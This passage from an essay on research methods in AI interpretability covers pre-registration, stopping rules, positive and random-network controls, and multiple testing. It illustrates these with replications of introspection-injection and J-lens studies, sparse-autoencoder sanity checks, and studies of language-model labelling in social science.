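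This is good evidence that the tool saves work on ordinary benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about rare abilities, because the weakest model in the nine settings scored about 5% and never triggered the special rule, which Pilditch validated separately. In one of his simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. A precise estimate can also be wrong if the model did not get a fair chance. AISI's *Optimal stopping* mentions earlier findings that fixed budgets can make evaluations underestimate what newer models can do, and more repetitions under the same tight budget would not correct that.

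### A protocol for 28 layers and 4 prompts

The researcher can now write her plan for the careful pattern. She randomly splits 600 journeys with three changes into a main set and a reserve set of 300 each, and keeps some extra problems for the gate. Her smallest effect of interest is 10 percentage points.

| Stage | Rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Without any added pattern, the model solves at least 90 of 100 journeys with one change, and between 20 and 80 of 100 with three. A "French" pattern, added at layer 14 by the same software, makes it answer in French at least 45 times in 50 | If any part fails, she may repair the setup once and repeat the gate on new problems. After a second failure she reports that she could not test the hypothesis |
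| Primary test | Layer 14, prompt 1, one fixed strength. The model attempts each main problem once with the careful pattern and once with the random one | If p < 0.04, she reports the effect and stops |
| Permitted alternatives | Prompts 2, 3 and 4 at layer 14, and layers 7 and 21 with prompt 1, all on the main set | She picks the one with the largest gain and claims nothing yet |
| Confirmation | The chosen alternative, once, on the reserve set | If p < 0.01, she reports an effect in that configuration |
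| Stop | No more layers, prompts, strengths or scoring rules | She runs equivalence tests on the primary and confirmation results. If both 90% intervals lie within ±10 points, she reports no effect of that size; otherwise the result is inconclusive |

Requiring 20 to 80 correct answers at the gate avoids floor and ceiling effects. The French pattern is a positive control for the software. The thresholds of 0.04 and 0.01 add up to 0.05, so the whole procedure has a false-positive rate of at most 5%. She needs no Holm correction because she uses the alternatives only to choose a candidate, which she then tests once on new problems from the reserve set. If she had no reserve set, she would apply Holm's method to the alternatives at a total level of 0.01.

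Suppose the gate passes and neither test is significant. She might then report:

"The careful pattern changed accuracy by 1 point at layer 14 (90% interval −3.4 to 5.4). In the best of five alternative configurations, it changed accuracy by 2 points on new problems (90% interval −2.5 to 6.5). We found no effect of 10 points in either configuration, and we did not test the other 106."

The final clause matters because an effect could still exist at layer 24 with prompt 3. If she later searches there, she can call the search exploratory and confirm anything she finds on another new set of problems. The plan takes at most 4,450 answers if the gate passes the first time, while running all 112 configurations on the main set would take 67,200.

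### Registered Reports

Some journals review a plan like this before the researcher collects any data, in a format called a Registered Report. If reviewers approve the question and methods, the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results. Reviewers also ask for checks that the experiment can test its hypothesis, such as positive controls and tests for floor effects. The baseline check and the stopping rule therefore appear in one document, which reviewers see while the researcher can still change both.

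Campbell and Gustafson report that these journals usually require a sample large enough to detect the expected effect with 90% probability. This requirement is hard to meet for researchers with expensive methods or small budgets. It also relies on a guess about the size of the effect, which is often too high because published effects tend to be exaggerated. Some journals let researchers commit to a strength of evidence instead. They then collect data until a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another, reaches a set value, such as 6, in favor of either hypothesis.

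Registered Reports seem to make null results much more visible. Patra and Jha cite Scheel and colleagues' comparison of psychology papers, in which 96% of standard articles and 44% of Registered Reports supported their first hypothesis. Part of that gap could come from researchers choosing the format for riskier hypotheses, but 96% seems too high to reflect how often psychologists' hypotheses are correct.

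*Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (Bett, Baldassare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several software engineering conferences now accept Registered Reports. It compares the available templates with published guidelines for experiments and finds that no template fully covers the guidelines. Time is a more serious obstacle for AI evaluations, since a company may replace a model while reviewers are still discussing the plan. Ordinary pre-registration takes only as long as writing and posting the plan, and a researcher can do it before the model is released.

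### The case against pre-registration

Rubin (2020) argues in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* that pre-registration adds little to other kinds of openness. It gives what he calls historical transparency, which lets readers compare a study with its original plan. He prefers contemporary transparency, where the researcher explains her choices, publishes her data, materials and code, and shows whether her conclusion survives other reasonable analyses. If she planned test A but used test B, readers should ask whether B is a good test, which they can judge without knowing about A.

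Rubin applies this to multiple testing with a joke about jelly beans. A researcher tests 20 colours for a link with acne and finds one only for green. If she claims that jelly beans of any colour are linked to acne, she must correct for 20 tests, and readers will see all 20 colours in her public data. Deleting the other 19 would be fraud, and a fraudster could fake a pre-registration too. If she claims only that green jelly beans are linked to acne, he thinks she needs no correction, because each colour is a separate hypothesis.

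Both arguments are weaker for experiments on AI models. An honest researcher may leave a prompt out of the public data because she tried it for ten minutes, abandoned it and thinks of it as debugging. Claims about models are also often claims that at least one of the things tested shows an effect. "The model represents carefulness somewhere" is a claim of this kind, even if the evidence comes from layer 17 alone. If the researcher limits her claim to layer 17, she still reports that layer only because it did best. With 28 independent layers and no real effect, there would be a 76% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level.

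Rubin also defends testing until a result is significant, arguing that the result could still go against the researcher's prediction. It could, but counting only results in the predicted direction just halves the false positive rate. With ten looks at the data and no effect, she would get a significant result in that direction nearly 10% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single test. Rubin adds that optional stopping does no harm in Bayesian tests, and Pilditch says the same of Bayesian inferences in general. A Bayesian probability keeps its meaning however the researcher decided to stop, but only if the assumptions behind it are sound, and it doesn't guarantee that she will be wrong at most 5% of the time.

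He is right that an ordinary null result is an absence of evidence, and he therefore sees limited value in publishing more of them. But an equivalence test can provide evidence that any effect is smaller than a chosen margin, and pre-registration shows that the researcher chose that margin before seeing the results.

Another worry is that pre-registration suits exploratory research badly. Nobody has a theory for predicting which layer of a new model should respond to a careful pattern, so a plan written on the first day may commit the researcher to a poor test. The usual reply is that she can explore freely, label the results as exploratory, and register a plan only for the confirmation. She can also register the search itself, with a permutation test on the best result. Rubin would object to the exploratory label, because he thinks a hypothesis that follows from established theory is no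 less credible when the researcher thinks of it after seeing the data. That seems right when the theory is specific, but the argument is weaker when any of 112 configurations would have fitted the theory equally well.

Rubin concedes that many researchers do not provide enough contemporary transparency, and that pre-registration can be useful in those cases. Evaluation software could make their work more transparent by automatically saving every run, so that the public record includes abandoned prompts. A complete log would show how many configurations the researcher tried, which is more than many pre-registrations achieve. It would not show which result would have made her give up, so she has to write that rule down before starting the runs.

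## Two replications that kept searching after a null result

In 2026, two experimenters tried to replicate findings from Anthropic, got null results, and kept changing their settings without having decided beforehand what would make them stop. One was looking in an open model for an ability that Anthropic had reported in Claude, and the other was testing a technique for reading a network's internal activity. Both published their failures and described what they had tried, so readers can check how much the extra searching added. They learned some useful things from it, but neither had first shown that the setup could reproduce a known success.

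### Adding a concept to a model's activity

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether a model can notice changes in its own internal state. Asking the model is not enough, because models learn from human writing how people talk about their thoughts and can imitate it. Lindsey therefore changed the state himself, so that he knew the right answer.

To get a pattern for a concept such as dust, he recorded the activity at one layer just before the model replied to "Tell me about dust", and subtracted the average for other words. He did this for 50 randomly selected words. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into its mind, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While it answered, he added the pattern to the activity at the same layer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies, and a success had to meet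 four criteria:

- The model answers that it notices an injected thought.
- It names the right concept.
- It reports noticing the thought before it first mentions the concept.
- The reply is coherent.

The third criterion matters because the pattern for "amphitheaters" can make a model write about amphitheaters, and the model could then work out what happened by reading its own odd sentence. One reply counts as a failure because the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence and then changed its answer.

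Lindsey injected concepts at many layers and several strengths. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time at a layer roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. Strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. The model usually missed weaker injections, and stronger ones made it ramble about the concept or write nonsense.

Since 20% is the best result of a search, it is probably a little too high. It is also imprecise. If he tried each of the 50 concepts once at that setting, 20% is 10 successes, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 33%. But the search alone could not have produced the effect. A model would hardly ever name a randomly chosen word by luck, and the released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

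The injection might have worked by making the model more likely to answer yes. To check this, he injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model did not answer yes more often. Random patterns had to be much stronger before the model detected any, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. The model might also have reported detections only as a way to bring up the concept. When he told it that it could discuss any concept if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials.

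### No successes in 400 trials

The blog post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* repeated the experiment on Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. The test used two concepts (love and capital letters), five strengths and two framings of the prompt, with 20 trials of each combination. All injections were at layer 84 of 126, again about two-thirds of the way through. None of the 400 replies met all four criteria, and there were no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection.

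How much this rules out depends on which trials a reader is willing to pool. The zero-success formula gives these limits:

| Trials assumed to share one success rate | Number | Highest rate still compatible with no successes |
|---|---|---|
| One concept, strength and framing | 20 | 13.9% |
| One strength, with both concepts and both framings | 80 | 3.7% |
| All trials | 400 | 0.7% |

A combination with a true success rate of 20% would give no successes in 20 trials only about 1% of the time (0.8^20). The 13.9% limit also holds for all 20 combinations at once without a correction for multiple testing, because if any one of them had a higher rate, a table of all zeros would occur less than 5% of the time. The last row is the most impressive but the least useful, because it averages over strengths that were too weak or too strong to produce any success.

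All three limits apply only to these two concepts. Lindsey's 20% is an average over 50 concepts, and he found that the model failed to detect some concepts at strengths where it detected others. If one concept in five always worked on Llama and the rest never did, two concepts chosen at random would both fail 64% of the time, no matter how many trials each received. The author chose concepts that had worked on Claude, which helps only if the same concepts work on both models.

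After the null result, the author tried more finely spaced strengths and layers 70, 90 and 100, still without success. Weak injections left the text coherent but without the concept, while strong ones produced the concept surrounded by nonsense, such as "caps caps caps". For capital letters, the output switched from one to the other at a strength of about 11. The author found no setting that gave both the concept and coherent text.

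The extra configurations all failed, which strengthens the null result for the settings they covered. But all four layers were in the later half of the network, and the author tested no new concepts. A stopping rule could have limited the search to five strengths and reserved the remaining trials for other concepts. Testing forty concepts, with two trials at each of five strengths, would also have taken 400 trials. If one concept in five worked reliably at at least one of those strengths, the chance of finding none that worked would have been about 0.01%.

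### The missing positive control

The 80 trials without an injection were negative controls. A model that always denied detecting anything would have passed them and scored zero on the other 400 trials. The experiment also needed a positive control, in which the same setup detected introspection in a model already known to show it.

The nonsense about capitals is a partial positive control. It shows that the pattern reached the model and had the intended meaning, but not that the setup could have produced a success. The author used a version of the model compressed to the 8-bit FP8 format so it would fit on rented hardware, and the injection software probably differed from Anthropic's. Either difference could have disrupted the effect. The author acknowledges both problems and the small number of concepts.

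Nobody outside Anthropic can run this test on Claude, but the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was another candidate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Vogel had already replicated the detection result on it. If the author's software and grader had also found nothing in Qwen, the null result on Llama would have been little evidence about Llama.

That control would have needed more than 20 trials. In *Same size, different mind*, the blogger bamdad found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B named the right concept 2.3% of the time. At that rate, 20 trials would produce no successes 63% of the time, and a 95% chance of at least one success would require about 130 trials.

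bamdad also warns that a positive control may not be enough. A strength chosen to keep the text coherent turned out to be far too weak for detection, and the resulting null passed every check, including a working positive control. The remedy was to measure the size of the concept's pattern and match the injection to the strength in the original paper. This matters for Llama because a strength of 10 on one model may be a much larger or smaller disturbance than a strength of 10 on another.

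### Another test of the same model

Lederman and Mahowald ran the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and the same Llama-3.1-405B, with 821 concepts. At each strength from 7 to 10, Llama claimed to detect at least 25% of injections at the best layer, and it gave no false alarms. At strength 11 its text became almost entirely incoherent. If the two studies' scales are comparable, which is uncertain, only one of the blog author's original five strengths (5, 10, 12, 15 and 18) was between 7 and 10.

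The models often could not name what they had detected. They tended to guess common, concrete words, and "apple" made up 21% of Llama's wrong guesses. A model can therefore detect many injections and still score zero under a rule that requires the right name. The two results on Llama are compatible, and together they show that the blog post's null result applies to all the criteria together, not to detection alone.

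Some of the detections were probably not genuine either. When Lederman and Mahowald injected a pattern and asked whether *another* model had received a thought, the models at many layers said yes about as often as when asked about themselves, although they had no evidence about the other model. Qwen answered yes in up to 12–16% of trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, compared with 30–60% for the real question. *Introspection or entropy?* reports that injections in open models also raise the score for "yes" on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?"

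Lederman and Mahowald still think that some of the detection is real, but they searched harder than researchers usually do for reasons to doubt a positive result, and their further tests made them more cautious. They had originally argued that the models had direct access to their internal states, because at some layers the models detected injections in themselves much more often than in others. But when they tried longer versions of the question about the model itself, detection fell there too. Prompt length could therefore explain much of the difference, so they withdrew the argument.

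### Does the null result implicate post-training?

The blog author tentatively concludes that this kind of introspection comes from Anthropic's post-training, the training that turns a model into an assistant, at the scale of its largest models. Post-training probably does matter. Lindsey found that base models' detection rate was no higher than their false alarm rate, and Macar and colleagues found that detection was strongest when models answered as their trained assistant character.

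This doesn't show that Anthropic's post-training is special, because Claude and Llama also differ in their original training data and probably in their architecture and size, and the two experiments used different software. A fair test would give the same base model two kinds of post-training and keep everything else fixed. Lindsey cautions that the differences between his post-trained models could come from either stage of training.

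A commenter on the post suggested that *Introspection or entropy?* explained the results better. The author replied that this work had tested no Anthropic models and so could not be used to assess the claim about post-training. But the same objection applies to the author's own experiment, which also tested no Anthropic models and relied on published figures for Claude.

The prompt may also matter more than post-training. Another team raised a model's sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.2% by adding accurate information to the prompt about how introspection in AI models works, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The experiment tried only two framings, so Llama may have needed a different one. The author therefore goes too far in claiming to have falsified the idea that large post-trained models can generally introspect. The experiment is better evidence against the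 narrower claim that any such model will match Claude's 20% under roughly the same conditions.

### A null result from 78,000 measurements

*OWMI*, a set of tests for introspection, searched much more widely, taking more than 78,000 measurements on eight open models from seven families. One group of tests covered six depths, from layer 8 to layer 31. *OWMI* compared each real intervention with a matched sham, a dummy intervention used as a negative control. It also found a null result, as no model's reports distinguished the two.

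They measured discrimination with the AUROC, the chance that a real intervention scores higher than a sham. Guessing gives 0.5, and the pooled result over 11,216 paired trials was about 0.5007. An equivalence test put any advantage below 0.15 percentage points. The Llama replication had no such evidence.

The limit is surprisingly tight, since even 11,216 independent scores in each condition would give a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, too large to support it. The models must therefore have given almost the same report for the real intervention and its sham. Either they could not tell the two apart, or they gave nearly the same answer to everything, which would be a floor effect. Testing more layers or running more trials could not separate these explanations, but a positive control in the same answer format could.

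### A lens on the layers of GPT-2

The other replication tested whether a method for reading a model's activity worked, rather than whether the model had an ability. At its last layer, a language model converts its running total of activity into a score for each possible next token. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies this final step to the running total at an earlier layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. It assumes that earlier layers represent information in the same way as the last one.

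Anthropic researchers introduced the J-lens in 2026 to remove that assumption. It first multiplies the earlier activity by a matrix, J, which they estimate from sample texts and which describes how small changes at that layer carry through the rest of the network. If h is the activity at a layer and U is the final step:

Logit lens: scores = U(h)

J-lens: scores = U(J × h)

A self-described beginner compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. For each of 60 prompts, the experimenter took the model's top choice of next token and looked up its rank in each lens's list. A rank near the top means the model's answer could already be read with that lens at that layer. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers. Its median rank was in the thousands at early layers, while the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43.

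The J-lens also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five places ahead, although it is meant to show what a model is about to output. The gap was 8 to 9 nats, meaning the J-lens gave the right token a probability roughly 3,000 to 8,000 times lower.

The experimenter wrote new code to run on an old Mac and checked it in two ways. When J left the activity unchanged, the two lenses gave identical results, as they should. The calculated effects of small changes also matched the effects of making those changes in the network. These are good checks of the arithmetic, but they do not show that the J-lens worked well on any model with this code.

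### Five changes after the first null

The experimenter then made five changes.

| Change | What happened to the numbers | Layers where the J-lens won |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate J from 150 texts instead of 30 | Median rank still as poor as 12,717 at early layers | 0 of 11 |
| Remove a built-in preference for common tokens | At the first layer, the logit lens went from rank 43 to 910 and the J-lens from 2,759 to 40,992 | 0 of 11 |
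| Keep only the largest 1% of the entries in J | The J-lens put commas, spaces and other filler at the top | 7 of 11 |
| Raise a fitting setting, skip_first, from 0 to 16 and then 32 | Average early-layer rank improved from 8,320 to 1,937 and then 408 | 0 of 11 |
| Use GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters | Gap on later tokens was 5.0 to 7.3 nats | 1 of 23 |

Keeping 1% of the entries nearly produced a false finding. Seven wins in 11 is weak evidence, since fair coin flips would do at least as well 27% of the time, but a reader who saw only that version might have concluded that a simplified J-lens worked. The experimenter looked at the tokens and found only nine different top choices across 60 prompts. The surviving entries came mostly from two parts of GPT-2's activity that are always unusually large. The lens scored well because it produced common tokens regardless of the prompt.

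A stopping rule would have limited the number of such variants and required confirmation on new prompts. That protects against lucky results, but filler would score well on new prompts too. A negative control would have caught the filler, for instance by scoring the lens's list for each prompt against the answer to a different prompt. A lens that reads the model's activity should do much worse on the mismatched answers.

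The improvement from skip_first is more important than the experimenter's summary suggests. Changing this one setting made the ranks about 20 times better, and they were still improving at the highest value tried. The original researchers also used about 1,000 texts, compared with at most 150 here. J may therefore have been badly estimated, in which case the comparison tested the estimate rather than the method. A gate could have required similar results from two separate sets of texts before the comparison began.

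The experimenter also misread the results for the larger model, writing that the gap on later tokens had widened with scale. The gap in GPT-2 medium grew from 5.0 nats for the next token to 7.3 for the fifth, but at every distance it was smaller than the 8 to 9 nats in GPT-2 small. It therefore shrank in the larger model, as the experimenter had said it should if the J-lens's advantages emerge with scale. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't support the claim that the gap widens. The J-lens's single win is also doubtful, because the post reports a rank of 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens, which would be a narrow loss unless the figures were swapped.

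### Was there anything for the J-lens to read?

Anthropic presented the J-lens as a way to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, and studied it in Claude. The replication does not show that GPT-2 small holds concepts in this way. The experimenter instead tested next-token prediction, and the logit lens is unusually good at this on GPT-2. The post cites work by Belrose and colleagues in which another improved lens clearly beat the logit lens on only one of four models of about this size. The J-lens therefore had little room to improve on the logit lens, though this does not explain why it did so much worse.

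A better first step would have been to run the new code on a model where the J-lens had already worked. One was apparently available, since Neel Nanda's commentary on the original research, published with that of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open model. If the code had reproduced one of those findings, its failure on GPT-2 would have been evidence about GPT-2. Otherwise, the experimenter could have skipped all five changes and looked for the fault in the code or the estimate of J.

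## Layer searches that a random control also passes

The J-lens experimenter tried five changes one after another. A brain scan analysis tests thousands of locations at once, which can be misleading. Bennett and colleagues demonstrated this by showing a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while it was in an MRI scanner. A few locations in the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the photographs when they tested each location separately, but none did after they corrected for the number of tests.

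The salmon's brain seemed active because so many parts of it were tested, and a search through enough layers and prompts can produce a positive result by chance in the same way. A scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. If researchers test 10,000 voxels at a threshold of 0.001, they should expect ten false positives even when there is no brain activity. Neighbouring voxels also share noise, so false positives tend to form clusters that look like an active brain region.

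In the preprint position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that research on the insides of neural networks has a similar problem. Several standard methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. These methods include feature attribution (scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the output), probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses, in which researchers alter a network's activity and watch what changes.

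Unlike the salmon's brain, which held no information about the photographs, a random network holds information about its input because its activity depends on the words it receives. A stricter threshold was enough to remove the effect in the salmon, but a probe can find the information in a random network on every repetition, so no correction for multiple tests will remove it. The researcher has to compare the trained network with a random one.

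### Probes on a network that has learned nothing

Méloux and colleagues trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activity of BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. They then trained probes on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. No layer of the original BERT did significantly better than the random versions, although the later layers showed a growing advantage. This is probably because a random network still responds in a similar way each time "terrible" appears, and a probe can learn to associate that response with bad reviews.

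They ran the same comparison on two other tasks.

| What the probe predicts | Against guessing | Against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a review is positive (BERT) | All layers better | No layer significantly better |
| Each word's part of speech (BERT) | Large advantage | Only the middle layers better |
| A place's latitude and longitude (Pythia-160M) | Large advantage | Final layers better |

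In the third task, the researchers randomized the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network. A probe could explain about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after they had passed through the random layers. The control therefore shows what the later layers add, but not that the geography was present without training, because the embeddings were trained.

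Méloux and colleagues propose using this comparison as a routine test. A researcher applies her method to a number of random networks, counts how many score at least as well as the real one, and calculates the p-value as in a permutation test. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a test with so few networks can give a significant result at the 0.05 level.

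Even if the random networks have entirely new weights, the test can still give a false positive up to 5% of the time, so their claim that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain is too strong. A researcher who applies the test to each of BERT's 12 layers also has 12 chances of a false positive. Bonferroni's correction would require a p-value of 0.0042 or lower, but 100 random networks cannot give one below 0.0099, so she would need at least 239. Comparing the best layer of the real network with the best layer of each random one takes less computation, because it gives a single p-value that needs no correction.

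Méloux and colleagues' other proposal concerns explanations that fit equally well. They describe a tiny network in which parts A and B each copy the input, and the output is on if either part is on. Switching off either part alone changes nothing, so each seems to explain the behaviour completely. Reporting only A would be arbitrary, and collecting more data of the same kind would not help. They recommend reporting every explanation that fits, or adding experiments that can separate them, such as forcing A on while the input is off. They exempt exploratory work.

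### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder splits a network's activity into separate features. One layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B represents each token with 2,304 numbers. An autoencoder might learn 73,728 features and rebuild each token's numbers by adding together about a hundred of the features. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a concept, and they have found some that respond to legal terms or DNA sequences.

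Nobody can inspect that many features by hand, so researchers use a language model to score them. The model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it. It is then given passages with certain tokens marked and uses the description to predict whether those tokens activate the feature. The usual score is the AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether high scores depend on the network having learned anything. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. The paper passed peer review for ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. The team compared five versions of each Pythia language model they studied, with sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the models and scored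 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder.

| Version | What it contains | Score in the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | The normal weights | Well above chance |
| Initial | The weights before any training | Similar to trained |
| Randomized | Noise with the same mean and variance as the trained weights | Similar to trained |
| Randomized except embeddings | The same, but with the trained token tables | Similar to trained |
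| Noise control | Trained weights, but each token gets a new random embedding every time it appears | Near chance |

The noise control suggests that the score depends on a word looking the same each time it occurs. Untrained networks scored well when it did, and a trained network scored near chance when it did not. Many features in the random networks respond to only one token. In one fully randomized network, a feature was most active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described the feature as responding to nouns for individuals or entities "possessing or having authority over something". A reader who saw only that description might think the network had a concept of authority.

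To detect such features, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. They used entropy, which is zero if all the activity falls on one token and 2 bits if it is split equally among four. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones. The trained networks also had some features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

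Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score is insufficient evidence of learned computation, and they recommend random networks as a routine baseline. They do not conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained networks. The scores separated trained from random networks better in small models, and earlier work had found a clear difference in one-layer transformers. Another team found that autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. The problem may be worst for language, where a single word is often already a meaningful category.

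### Random parts inside the autoencoder

A researcher can also keep the trained network and randomize part of the autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, listed by ICML 2026) tested three versions of this control. One fixed the features' directions at random values, another randomly fixed the patterns that activate the features, and the third let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These versions came close to fully trained autoencoders on four standard measures.

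| Measure | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activity's variance rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These versions are only partly random, because the rest of each autoencoder still trains normally. The limited-movement version keeps each feature's direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The learned component can therefore be as large as 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a learned component of 0.6 is large. The results show that autoencoders can score well without freely learned features, but they do not show that the features in these autoencoders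 are meaningless.

As a form of positive control, Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and checked whether autoencoders could recover them. Four designs each reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. They recovered mostly the common features. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activity well while missing most of the features behind it.

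### The best of 396,000 neurons

Random controls can be too easy to beat if they get fewer attempts than the researcher had. An unreviewed write-up from 2026 describes an attempt to extract facts from language models and check them against a database, in which two apparent successes disappeared under a stricter comparison. An online forum automatically rejected the write-up under a rule against AI-assisted writing, so its figures deserve less trust than those above.

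The first apparent success came from a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features. The experimenters looked for features that reliably responded to one category, such as humans, and 41 passed their test. But 23 random directions also passed, as did five features when the experimenters shuffled the category labels.

Part of the problem was that 63% of the examples were humans, and each feature had only about eight usable examples. A feature that responded to eight examples at random would have a 2.5% chance (0.63^8) of responding only to humans, so about 610 of the 24,576 features would do so. The test's other requirement must have removed most of these, but not enough.

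In the revised test, a feature had to beat the best of 24,576 random directions, and none did. The experimenters had allowed themselves one retry, specified in advance, and stopped when it also found nothing. They correctly called the result inconclusive, because eight examples per feature are too few to find much. The wider random search may not be the only reason the 41 features disappeared. The revised test also removed a pattern common to all the examples and required each feature to fit its category better than any other, and either change could have eliminated some features.

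The second case is a cleaner example of an unequal search. The experimenters searched about 396,000 neurons for single neurons that would make a model write particular programming idioms, such as the Python code for reversing a list, and found matches for all 13 idioms. Their control of 500 random directions matched none. When they searched as many random directions as neurons, the neurons produced between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many matches as the random directions, and both produced a top-ranked match for 11 of the 13 idioms.

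Suppose each candidate gets a score, and the scores of random directions follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best real neuron scores 4.5. The table shows how that score compares with the results of random searches of different sizes.

| Random directions searched | Typical best score | Chance that at least one reaches 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.0 | 0.2% |
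| 24,576 | 4.0 | 8% |
| 396,000 | 4.6 | 74% |

The neuron looks like a discovery when compared with 500 random directions, but it is slightly worse than the best direction typically found among 396,000. The permutation test on the best configuration follows the same principle.

The random control must match the real neurons in weight size as well as in the number of attempts. Otherwise, real neurons may produce larger effects than random directions simply because their weights are larger. Heap and colleagues addressed this by giving their random weights the same mean and variance as the trained ones.

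A matched search can also miss real effects. A neuron that scores 4.5 might encode the idiom, but a search this wide cannot distinguish that from chance. The neuron search used only the model's fixed weights, so there was no held-out data for confirming the top-scoring neuron. The researcher would need a different experiment, such as switching the neuron off and checking whether the model stops writing the idiom.

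### Shuffling the training data

Another control keeps the network's training but removes the structure from its data. A single experimenter used it in an unreviewed 2026 post about small transformers trained on seven kinds of sequence, including Bach's music, city routes and flight records. The hypothesis was that a network keeps a piece of information in its activity only if predicting the next token requires it.

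The experimenter published numerical predictions for two kinds of sequence before training the networks, and both failed. The first was that a probe for the starting cell of a maze path would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained network than on an untrained one, because a network following the path should not need to remember where the path began. The probe scored 0.15 higher (0.20 against 0.05). The second was that a network trained on web-server logs would not keep a running count of large responses, but a probe for that count scored 0.29 higher on the trained network than on an untrained one, or 0.22 higher after the experimenter allowed for position in the sequence.

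After the maze result, the experimenter suggested that networks also copy early tokens forward whether or not those tokens are useful. This idea correctly predicted that the network trained on server logs would retain the size of the first response. The post lists two successes for the idea, but the maze result cannot count as a test because it inspired the idea.

The shuffled controls help show where a successful probe gets its information. The experimenter trained one network on the real sequences, one on sequences with tokens shuffled within each sequence, and one with tokens shuffled across the whole dataset. Shuffling within a sequence destroys order but preserves which tokens occur together. If a probe scores 85% on real data and 80% on data shuffled this way, most of its accuracy comes from word statistics, and about five points depend on order.

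The experiment on the flight records had a similar result, although it used a transplant rather than a probe. The experimenter copied activity from one sequence into another and measured how far the network's predictions changed to match. The effect was 0.47 with real data, 0.31 with internal shuffling and zero with full shuffling, so about two-thirds of it remained without any information about order. This estimate is rough because networks trained on different data may solve the task in different ways.

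For city routes, a probe for location beat the untrained network by more than 0.5 with real data and by only 0.01 with full shuffling. The map that this result seems to reveal mostly reflected which streets appear near each other in the data, since about 0.74 of the 0.94 transplant effect was already present in the embeddings, before any layer had processed the route.

For most of the networks, the experimenter also checked whether the network had learned its task. The city network, for example, chose a connected street 99.7% of the time. But the experimenter did not check whether the maze network could choose valid steps. This matters little for the starting cell, which the probe found anyway. But the probe did not find distance in the maze, which the experimenter had also expected the network to represent. Without a baseline check, that null result could just mean the network never learned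 to navigate.

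## Changing the prompt until the answer changes

Searching through a model's layers requires special software and access to its weights, but anyone can reword a question, run it again and keep the wording that gives the result they wanted.

### Labels that change the conclusion

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, for example by marking each sentence of a party manifesto as economically left-wing or right-wing. They then use the labels to test a hypothesis, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of right-wing sentences than Labour ones. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this leads to a wrong conclusion.

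The researchers took 37 labelling tasks that already had reliable labels, mostly from people. They had 18 models label the same texts, using five to seven prompts per task. For each of 2,361 hypotheses, they ran the same statistical test on the existing labels and on each set of model labels. They counted the conclusion from the model labels as wrong when the two tests disagreed about whether there was a significant effect, or about its direction.

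| Source of the labels | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

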